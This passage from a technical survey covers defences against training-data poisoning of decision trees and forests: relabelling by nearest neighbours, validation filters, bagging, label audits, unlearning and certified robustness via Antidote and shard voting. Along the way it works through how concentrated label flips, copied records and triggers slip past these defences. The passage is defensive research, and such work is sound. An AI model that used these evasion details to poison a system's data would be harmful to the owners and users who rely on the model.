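The owner can measure how much an honest batch normally changes the model by retraining on trusted data. Suppose a suspicious batch makes up 5% of the training set and the rest is trustworthy. The owner sets aside a random 5% of the trusted records, trains one model with them and one without, and measures churn and the change in error. The owner does this 99 times, with a new random batch each time. If the suspicious batch causes more churn than all 99 honest ones, chance is an unlikely explanation, because an honest batch would do so only about 1 time in 100, as in the random-flip test.

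A full bootstrap leaves out about 37% of the records, so using it as the comparison would set the threshold far too high for a 5% batch.

The threshold for flagging a region should account for how many regions the owner tests. If the owner tests 40 regions separately, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, about two will be flagged by chance. The owner can instead record the largest change in any region at each clean retraining, and investigate only regions whose change exceeds nearly all of those maxima. Small regions have noisy error rates that can dominate the maxima, so it helps to merge leaves with only a handful of test records.

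The retrained models also show which changed predictions to investigate. A changed prediction matters much more for a record that all the clean models classified the same way than for one on which they split evenly. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) found that one extra bootstrap model identified fragile predictions better than the entropy of a single model's output on every chemistry dataset tested. It is unclear whether the experiments involved trees, but the check takes little enough computation to try on them.

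Sometimes the threshold is so high that a serious attack would stay below it. Turney points out that an unstable learning method cannot be used to monitor changes in the data, because its own variation hides them. A more stable model makes the check more sensitive. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* describes a method that trains many trees and picks one that is close to those from an earlier batch while keeping good accuracy. Across six medical datasets, choosing the most stable tree instead of the most accurate one cut the average distance by 38% and lowered a ranking score, where 1 is perfect, by 0.04. The paper did not test whether this makes poisoning easier to find.

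### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Paudice and colleagues paired their greedy attack with a repair that uses the labels of nearby records. For each training record, the repair finds the $k$ nearest others. If the most common label among them makes up at least a fraction $\eta$ of their labels, the repair assigns it to the record. The owner can repeat the procedure until no labels change.

Suppose 20 training records lie at $x = 1, 2, \dots, 20$, all truly negative, with $k = 4$ and $\eta = 0.75$. If an attacker flips the label of record 10, its neighbours 8, 9, 11 and 12 are all negative, so the repair restores its negative label. This works because the records in the region all truly belong to one class and the flip is isolated.

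Now suppose the attacker flips records 8, 9, 10, 12, 13 and 14. None of them has three negative neighbours out of four, so the repair leaves all six wrong labels in place. Record 11 still has its correct label, but its four neighbours are all positive, so the repair makes it positive too. The data now has seven wrong labels in a row, one more than before the repair, and a tree that splits on this feature can put them in a separate region.

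The method can also remove correct labels from genuine exceptions, such as the 20 positive records scattered among 180 negatives in region B. A record's nearest neighbours may belong to a different tree region, because distance usually depends on all the features and their scales, while a tree region may depend on only two or three features and ignore scale.

Paudice and colleagues tested the repair on linear classifiers. With 20% of labels flipped, it brought the error back to about what it was without flips on breast-cancer data and Spambase, and close to that on images of digits. On clean data it made the classifier slightly worse. A larger $k$ helped when there were many flips, while a larger $\eta$ left more of them unrepaired. Paudice and colleagues left attacks that coordinate groups of records to future work. *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (2023) gives an algorithm, with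 provable guarantees, for choosing label flips that mislead nearest-neighbour classification. An attacker who expects this repair could choose flips to evade it.

### Rejecting records that lower validation accuracy

Reject on Negative Impact, the filter that Alajaji tested, discards data that lowers accuracy on a trusted validation set. It measures damage directly, so it needs no assumptions about what poisoned records look like. According to Paudice and colleagues, it scales poorly to large datasets, since testing every record means training a model once for each one.

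Testing records one at a time can also fail on the kind of concentrated attack that does the most harm. Suppose a leaf has 20 training records, all truly negative, and the attacker flips the labels of 11. The leaf now predicts positive. If it receives 15 of 500 validation records, accuracy falls by three points. But removing any one of the flipped records leaves 10 positives and nine negatives, so the prediction stays wrong, accuracy doesn't change, and all 11 records pass the test.

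Removing all 11 would recover the three points. Removing a batch can correct the leaf only if the batch contains at least three of the 11, since removing three leaves eight positives against nine negatives. Grouping records by contributor therefore works well if one account supplied the poison and badly if 11 accounts supplied one flip each.

The validation set limits the filter as well. If the filter rejects only data that lowers accuracy by at least one percentage point, it always misses a reversed region that receives less than 1% of the inputs. A trigger or a copied record may not affect any validation record, and then removing it brings no measured benefit.

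### Bagging on small subsets

A repair can also leave the records unchanged and limit how many models each one helps train. The bagging defence that Calzavara and colleagues tested uses hash functions to form several small subsets of the training data, trains a separate forest on each, and takes a majority vote. Their tests used between 5 and 40 subsets, each holding between 2.5% and 20% of the records.

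When 40 models are each trained on a 10% subset of the data, a given record is used to train about four of them. In an ordinary forest, it is used to train about 63 of every 100 trees. A single copied record is nearly always enough to win the vote in a forest with default settings, but it would directly affect only about a tenth of the votes with these subsets.

Concentrated flips are harder to dilute. If an attacker flips 16 of the 20 records in a leaf, about four in five of the records that each subset draws from that leaf are wrong, however small the subsets are, so most models that learn anything about the region learn the wrong label. A model trained on a small subset may also miss the region even when the labels are clean, because a 10% subset has only about two of those 20 records. When the subsets don't overlap, counting votes can give a guarantee, which the next section explains.

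### How the defences did against Timber

Calzavara and colleagues tried nearest-neighbour relabelling and bagging against Timber and its faster variant, TES, with 10% of the training labels flipped. The table gives F1 scores on the test set.

| Dataset | Clean | Timber, no defence | Timber, neighbours | Timber, bagging | TES, no defence | TES, neighbours | TES, bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
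| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Each defence recovered 0.15 of F1 on average, about half of the loss caused by the attacks. The average remaining loss was 0.17 with relabelling and 0.16 with bagging.

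The results behind these averages vary widely by dataset. On Breast Cancer, bagging restored the forest to its clean score after Timber. Calzavara and colleagues attribute this to how easy the dataset is, since a tree with a single split already scores 0.95. On Musk2, the defended forests stayed between 0.32 and 0.40 below the clean score. The attacker had flipped nearly two-thirds of the positive labels, so most of the labels around a typical positive record were probably wrong. Neither the neighbours nor a random subset could supply enough correct labels.

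The two defences also differed on Spambase, where bagging recovered 0.16 after Timber and relabelling recovered 0.08. Relabelling may have recovered less because distance over 57 features does not reliably show which emails belong together, but the experiment did not test this.

The results probably overstate how well both defences work. Calzavara and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest F1 on a validation set, to show each defence at its best, and they did not test attacks designed to evade the defences. The original forests also did not use bootstrap sampling, so an ordinary bootstrapped forest might already have part of the benefit of bagging.

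### Auditing labels and retraining

A label audit ranks the training records by how suspicious their labels look, so that the owner can correct or delete the worst. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, judged audits by retraining the model on the remaining records. They tested no tree models. All their experiments used one type of neural network and one image dataset, in which an attacker had flipped 3% of the labels to plant a trigger.

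How well an audit worked depended heavily on which features it used to describe the images. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking from a nearest-neighbour check scored 0.546 with the poisoned network's own internal features and 0.967 with features from a general-purpose image model that had not been trained on the labels.

The likely lesson for trees is to avoid judging labels with a model that has already fitted them. A fully grown tree that trained on a flipped label predicts it with full confidence. Out-of-bag votes help with isolated flips, but they help less when flips are clustered, because the trees that missed one flipped record still trained on the flips around it. Tabular data has no obvious equivalent of the general-purpose image model, because columns mean different things in every dataset. The leaves of a trusted reference tree are a reasonable substitute,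 but nobody has shown that they work as well.

Dey and Islam also found that beyond some point, catching more of the flips stopped making the model safer, and a better ranking could leave a worse model. On one pair of classes, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, scored 0.959 for its ranking, and their own audit scored 0.951. When they deleted the same number of images with each method and retrained the model, the trigger still worked 67.3% of the time with Confident Learning and 25.7% with their audit.

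Suppose a tree has two leaves, each with 20 truly negative records, 11 of them flipped to positive, and the owner can delete six records. One audit finds six flips in the first leaf. Deleting them leaves five positives against nine negatives, which corrects that leaf, but the second stays wrong. Another audit also finds six flips, three in each leaf. Deleting those leaves eight positives against nine negatives in both leaves and corrects them both. If the splits stay the same, deleting the remaining 16 flips after the second audit wouldn't change either leaf's prediction.

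Nearest neighbours, the reference tree or the influence methods described earlier can rank the training records by how suspect they are. An owner should delete or correct the top 1%, 2% and 5% in turn, retrain each time, and measure the error in the suspect regions on trusted records. As a control, the owner should also delete the same number of randomly chosen records from the same classes.

### Deleting records from a forest

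Once the owner knows which records to remove, the simplest repair is to delete them all and retrain. Machine unlearning is a way to remove the records' influence without a full retraining. Exact unlearning methods produce a forest equivalent to one trained without those records.

Brophy and Lowd use stored label counts to regrow only the sub-trees that a deletion disturbs. They can also choose the top few splits of each tree at random, so that those splits hardly depend on the data and a deletion rarely disturbs them. On a physics dataset of 11 million records, full retraining took 1.3 hours, while deleting one record took an average of 0.283 seconds. The random splits raised test error by 0.5%. At that speed, retraining once is faster if the owner has more than about 17,000 records to delete.

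This speed requires more memory, and the forest and its data needed 6 to 26 times as much as an ordinary forest and its data. The owner also has to build the forest this way from the start, because an ordinary scikit-learn forest does not keep the necessary counts.

*DynFrs* reduces the work further by placing each record in only a share $q$ of the $T$ trees. A deletion then affects $qT$ trees, each trained on about $qn$ of the $n$ records, so regrowing them takes about $q^2$ of the work of full retraining, or a hundredth at $q = 0.1$. The method also postpones rebuilding by marking a sub-tree as out of date and regrowing only the path that the next prediction uses. In the experiments, deletion was 4,000 to 1.5 million times as fast as retraining. HedgeCut, the earlier system that keeps alternative sub-trees ready, can remove only about 0.1% of the training set, too little to undo an attack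 that changed 1%.

A low $q$ might also make a forest harder to poison with one copied record, for the same reason that bagging does, but the *DynFrs* experiments did not include an attack. Brophy and Lowd mention removing poisoned records as a use for their method but did not test this.

Unlearning removes only the records that an audit has flagged, so the repair depends on how accurately the audit identifies the poisoned ones. Deletion can also leave too few records in a region. If an attacker flipped the labels of 16 of the 20 records in a leaf, deleting those 16 leaves four. With a minimum leaf size of five, those four cannot form their own leaf, and the region may take its label from neighboring records. Restoring the correct labels is better when they are known. Both methods can add records as well as delete them, so the owner can remove each flipped record and add it back with the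 right label, which returns the leaf to 20 records.

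## Proving how many changed records a prediction can survive

A defence that stops one attack may fail against another. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* points out that attacks tailored to heuristic defences have defeated them. Testing with attacks has a similar limit, because a better attack might succeed where the tested ones failed.

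A certificate is a proof that no change to the training data within a stated budget would alter a prediction. If an attack succeeds with 12 label flips and a certificate covers four, the smallest number of flips that changes the prediction is between five and 12. One way to get a certificate is to analyse how a tree would train on every version of the data within the budget. Another is to change the training so that each record can affect only one of many votes.

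### Training on every possible dataset at once

Drews and colleagues built Antidote, a tool for the case in which an attacker has added up to $n$ records to the training set. The clean data could then be the training set with any $n$ or fewer records removed. With 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens and $n = 64$, there are more than $10^{174}$ possible clean training sets.

Antidote covers them all with abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that runs a program once on a description of many inputs. Here the description consists of the records at a node and the number of them that the attacker may have added. Antidote follows only the path of one test input, because splits on other branches cannot affect its prediction:

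1. For every candidate split, it calculates a range for the score, which is the impurity of the two children weighted by their sizes. A lower score means a larger gain.
2. It finds the range with the lowest upper limit and discards every split whose lower limit is above that. Any of the remaining splits might be the best one for some version of the data.
3. For each remaining split, it keeps the records on the test input's side and repeats the first two steps, up to the maximum depth.
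4. It calculates a range for each class's share of the records that are left. If one class's lowest share is above every other class's highest share, the prediction is the same for every version of the data.

Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, extended the tool to flipped labels and missing records. If an attacker can flip up to $l$ labels and a node has $m$ records, $c$ of them positive, their version, Antidote-P, puts the positive share between

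$$\frac{c - \min(l, c)}{m} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{c + \min(l, m - c)}{m}.$$

### Where the analysis loses precision

Both tools are sound, meaning they never certify a prediction that an attacker within the budget could change. But they can fail to certify predictions that are safe, because the ranges they calculate are often wider than the true ones.

Suppose a node has 50 positive and 50 negative records, the tree may split only once, and the attacker can flip four labels. Split A sends 45 positives and five negatives left, and split B sends 35 positives and 15 negatives left. The table gives their scores with Gini impurity.

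| Split | Score, no flips | True range, four flips | Calculated range, four flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 11.0 to 24.1 | 3.3 to 35.3 |
| B | 42 | 38.2 to 44.9 | 27.3 to 59.3 |

The true ranges are far apart, so A is always the better split, but Antidote-P has to keep both splits because the ranges it calculates overlap. They overlap partly because it allows four flips on each side, or eight in total, and partly because it calculates the limits of each share separately. The upper limit for A therefore combines a positive share of 0.98 with a negative share of 0.18, which add up to more than 1.

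Antidote-P can keep both splits and still certify an input that goes left under both A and B, since both leaves stay mostly positive. It cannot certify an input that goes left under A and right under B, because that input might get either label. Making the two splits tie actually takes ten flips, so the prediction survives any nine flips, but Antidote-P can prove only that it survives two.

Antidote's simpler version also loses precision on deeper trees because it merges the record sets that the remaining splits produce. In an example from Drews and colleagues, a node has nine records, one of which the attacker may have added, and the tool cannot choose between two neighbouring thresholds. Each threshold would leave five records on the test input's side. Merging the two sets gives back all nine records, but up to five of them may be absent. The more precise version keeps the sets separate,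 which takes more time and memory. With black-and-white digits, a depth of three and 64 added records, it certified 52 of 100 test images in an average of 32 seconds, using 1,650 MB. The merging version certified 15, in an average of 0.7 seconds, using 150 MB.

### What the tools could certify

Tree depth has a large effect on the running time. These figures are for the more precise version, with the same digits and the same budget of 64 added records (0.5% of the training set).

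| Maximum depth | Test accuracy | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.7% | 0.3 s |
| 2 | 97.4% | 0.5 s |
| 3 | 97.8% | 32 s |
| 4 | 98.3% | 933 s |

Numerical features slow the analysis much more, because they allow many more thresholds. When Drews and colleagues used the original greyscale images, Antidote certified 38 of 100 inputs at a depth of two, taking about 800 seconds each. At a depth of three, every attempt exceeded the one-hour limit, even with a budget of 0.05%. The number of features can affect running time more than the number of records. At a depth of three and a budget of about 0.5%, a mammography dataset with 664 records and five features took 0.2 seconds per input, while a breast-cancer dataset with 456 records and 30 features took 26 seconds.

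For label flips, Meyer and colleagues used three datasets, on drug use, reoffending (COMPAS) and income (Adult). The table shows the percentage of test predictions that Antidote-P certified at each budget.

| Dataset | Training records | Depth | 0.1% flipped | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 1,262 | 1 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.1 | 7.1 |
| COMPAS | 4,629 | 1 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 20.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
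| Adult | 32,561 | 2 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 34.8 | out of memory | out of memory |

A budget of 0.4% is five flips in the drug-use data but 130 in Adult, so a claim should include the number of flips as well as the percentage. Results were worst on COMPAS, probably because its best first split separates the classes least well, which leaves a smaller margin for flips to overcome.

The certification rate can also differ sharply between groups of people. On COMPAS, with 0.4% of labels flipped, Antidote-P certified 50.4% of predictions for White women, 38.8% for White men and none for Black people. Random tests also found more predictions that actually changed for Black people than for White people, so imprecision in the tool does not fully explain the gap.

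An owner who knows which labels an attacker could change can sometimes prove more predictions robust. When Meyer and colleagues allowed label flips only among Black people with positive labels, the certification rate on COMPAS at a 1% budget rose from 3.0% to 24.2%.

Many predictions had neither a certificate nor a known attack. A more precise tool might certify some of them, but not those that a single flip can change, such as most of a fully grown tree's predictions for its own training records. Both tools cover only single trees, not forests or boosted models.

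### Giving each record one vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) changes the training instead of analysing it. The method divides the training set into disjoint shards, trains a separate model on each, and takes a majority vote. A hash function assigns each record to a shard by calculating a number from the record's contents. Adding or removing one record therefore doesn't move any of the others, so it can change only one model and one vote.

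Suppose 50 shards vote 35 to 15. Each changed vote takes one from the leader and gives one to the runner-up, so it closes the gap by two. After nine changed records, the worst possible result is 26 to 24, and the prediction stands. Ten can force a tie at 25 to 25. In general, if the leading class has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up has $v_2$, the prediction survives

$$\left\lfloor \frac{v_1 - v_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

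changed records, where $t$ is 1 if a tie goes to the runner-up and 0 if it goes to the leader. With more than two classes, the owner calculates this against every other class and takes the smallest result.

The proof assumes that one bad record can make a shard's model give any answer, so it works for trees, forests and boosted models. The vote count also provides a certificate for each new input at prediction time, with no further analysis. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the protection extends to triggers, as long as the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data.

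The argument holds only if the shards are independent. Training on the same shard must always produce the same model, so the owner needs to fix the random seeds. No step before training may let one record affect several shards. For example, if the owner chooses features using all the training labels, a single flipped label could change the features that every model uses.

The number of label flips a prediction can survive also depends on the hash. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) defines a hash that uses both the features and the label, so flipping a label can move the record to another shard and change two votes. The 35-to-15 result would then survive only four flips. Levine and Feizi have a version for label flips that assigns records without using their labels, so each flip changes at most one vote.

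### Why an ordinary forest has no such guarantee

A forest also takes a vote, but bootstrap sampling puts each record in the training data of about 63% of the trees. Even if 100 trees agree, changing one record that 63 of them trained on could change the vote from 100–0 to 37–63. The counting argument cannot rule out a change from a single record, and Alparslan's copied records show that such changes do happen.

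Training each model on a smaller sample helps a prediction survive more changed records, because each record reaches fewer models. If each record reaches exactly 10 of 100 models, a unanimous vote survives four changed records, but five could change 50 votes and force a tie. With random samples, the number of models a record reaches varies, and *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* describes the published guarantees for bagging as probabilistic. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) avoids this randomness by using a fixed rule to give each record to several models, which can improve on the guarantee from disjoint shards.

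### Voting among random forests

Anisetti and colleagues applied the idea to tabular data in 2022, using between three and 21 random forests. Their method sorts the records into groups by a hash of their features. It then assigns each group's records to the forests in turn, so every forest gets a similar number from each group. The final prediction is the forests' majority vote.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs, after random label flips.

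| Dataset | Labels flipped | One forest | Three forests | 21 forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0% | 91.9 | 91.1 | 88.2 |
| | 10% | 88.4 | 89.6 | 89.0 |
| | 35% | 69.5 | 75.7 | 81.4 |
| Android malware | 0% | 98.8 | 98.5 | 97.1 |
| | 10% | 96.5 | 98.1 | 97.2 |
| | 35% | 76.3 | 84.0 | 96.2 |
| Spambase | 0% | 94.9 | 93.4 | 90.1 |
| | 10% | 91.7 | 93.1 | 90.5 |
| | 35% | 77.5 | 83.8 | 90.2 |

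With 35% of labels flipped, 21 forests did much better than one. With 10% flipped, three forests did best on all three datasets, and 21 forests did worse than one on Spambase. On a fourth, smaller dataset about eye disease, 21 forests still lost 9.3 points with 35% flipped, compared with 17.6 for a single forest.

All of this evidence measures overall accuracy under untargeted corruption, so it doesn't show how the ensemble would respond to flips concentrated in one region. The results also aren't certificates. Even a unanimous vote of 21 forests can survive at most 10 changed votes. For Spambase, that is 10 flips among 2,901 training records, or 0.3%, while the smallest tested attack flipped about 290.

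The step that deals out the records also weakens the guarantee against added records. Adding one record could shift every later record in its group to a different forest and so change many votes. Label flips don't cause this problem, because the features decide where each record goes. An owner who wants a certificate against added records should assign every record to a forest directly by hash.

### The price of a larger budget

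A vote among $k$ models can survive at most about $k/2$ changed records. To certify a budget of a share $b$ of $n$ training records, the owner therefore needs at least $2bn$ shards, which leaves an average of no more than

$$\frac{n}{2bn} = \frac{1}{2b}$$

records in each. For a 1% budget, that is 50 records per shard, however large the whole training set is. For 0.1%, it is 500. If the models don't all agree, the shards have to be smaller still.

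Models trained on so little data are less accurate. The 21 forests on Spambase were each trained on about 138 records, and their accuracy on clean data was already 4.8 points below that of a single forest. Levine and Feizi, who used neural networks, certified at least half of the MNIST test images against more than 500 added images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs, they could certify at least half against only nine added images.

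The trade-off may be unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* conjectures that if even the most data-efficient learner needs at least $m$ clean records to predict accurately, no defence can tolerate more than roughly $n/m$ poisoned records out of $n$. If this is true, shard voting with that learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

Computation is a smaller problem, because each model trains on a small shard. On the Android data, with 16 processor cores, Anisetti and colleagues trained a single forest in 3.2 seconds and three forests in 2.3 seconds. But total processor time rose from about 25 to 45 seconds, and peak memory from about 1 GB to 3.75 GB. Each prediction also requires running all the forests.

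### Tighter certificates for label flips

The vote-counting formula can underestimate how many label flips a prediction can survive, because changing a shard's vote may take more than one flip. In 2026, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* introduced EnsembleCert, which calculates how many flips it would take to change each model's vote, then finds the smallest total number that would overturn the result.

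With two classes, this means adding up the smallest numbers of flips needed to change individual votes. Suppose again that 50 shards vote 35 to 15, and that each of the 35 leading models needs at least three flips to change its vote. Forcing a tie requires changing ten votes, which takes at least 30 flips, so the prediction survives 29 flips instead of nine. With more classes, changing a vote to a third class can take fewer flips than changing it to the runner-up, but an algorithm can still find the minimum total in polynomial time.

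The new certificates also change the advice on how many shards to use, because fewer can be better. On CIFAR-10, in one setting, half of the correct predictions survived at least 219 flips with 10 shards, but only 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the figures were 356 flips with 12 shards and 82 with 1,200. A model trained on more data can be harder to change, and dividing the data too finely loses that advantage. In several experiments, a single model trained on all the data did better than any ensemble. More shards still helped with models that a few flips could change.

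These results do not cover trees, since the experiments used neural networks and linear classifiers, and the exact certificates rely on properties of very wide networks. But EnsembleCert can use any method that gives a minimum number of flips for each shard's model. An owner could train one shallow tree per shard, certify each tree with Antidote-P, and combine the results. The experiments did not include this approach, and it would help little if the trees were fully grown, because one flip might be enough to change each vote.

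### Reading a claim of certified robustness

A certificate covers only the kind of change its proof allows for. Antidote considers records that an attacker may already have added, so it checks what happens when records are removed. Its certificates do not cover records added later. In a fully grown tree, a prediction might stay the same when any ten records are removed, yet change when one wrongly labelled copy is added.

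| What the attacker does | Antidote | Antidote-P | Votes affected with hashed shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added a record before the analysis | Covered | Covered | One |
| Adds a record later | Not covered | Covered | One |
| Flips a label | Not covered | Covered | One if the hash ignores labels, otherwise up to two |
| Edits a record's features | Not covered | Covered as one removal and one addition | Up to two |

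The certificate also has to cover the model in use. A certificate for a tree of depth two does not apply to a forest trained on the same data, and an owner who adopts shard voting has to deploy the whole ensemble and accept its lower accuracy.

Meyer and colleagues warn that a certified prediction can still be wrong, because the proof shows only that the prediction stays the same. The German credit data, for example, has 700 records in one class and 300 in the other. A model that always predicted the majority label would make the same prediction for every input after any 199 label flips, but it would get every member of the smaller class wrong.

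Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only test inputs whose predictions are both correct and certified. It also gives a lower bound on the model's accuracy under any one attack. For example, if a model has an accuracy of 90% and a certified accuracy of 60% at nine flips, no set of nine flips can lower its accuracy on the test set below 60%. If the best nine-flip attack the owner can find lowers it to 78%, the worst case is between 60% and 78%.
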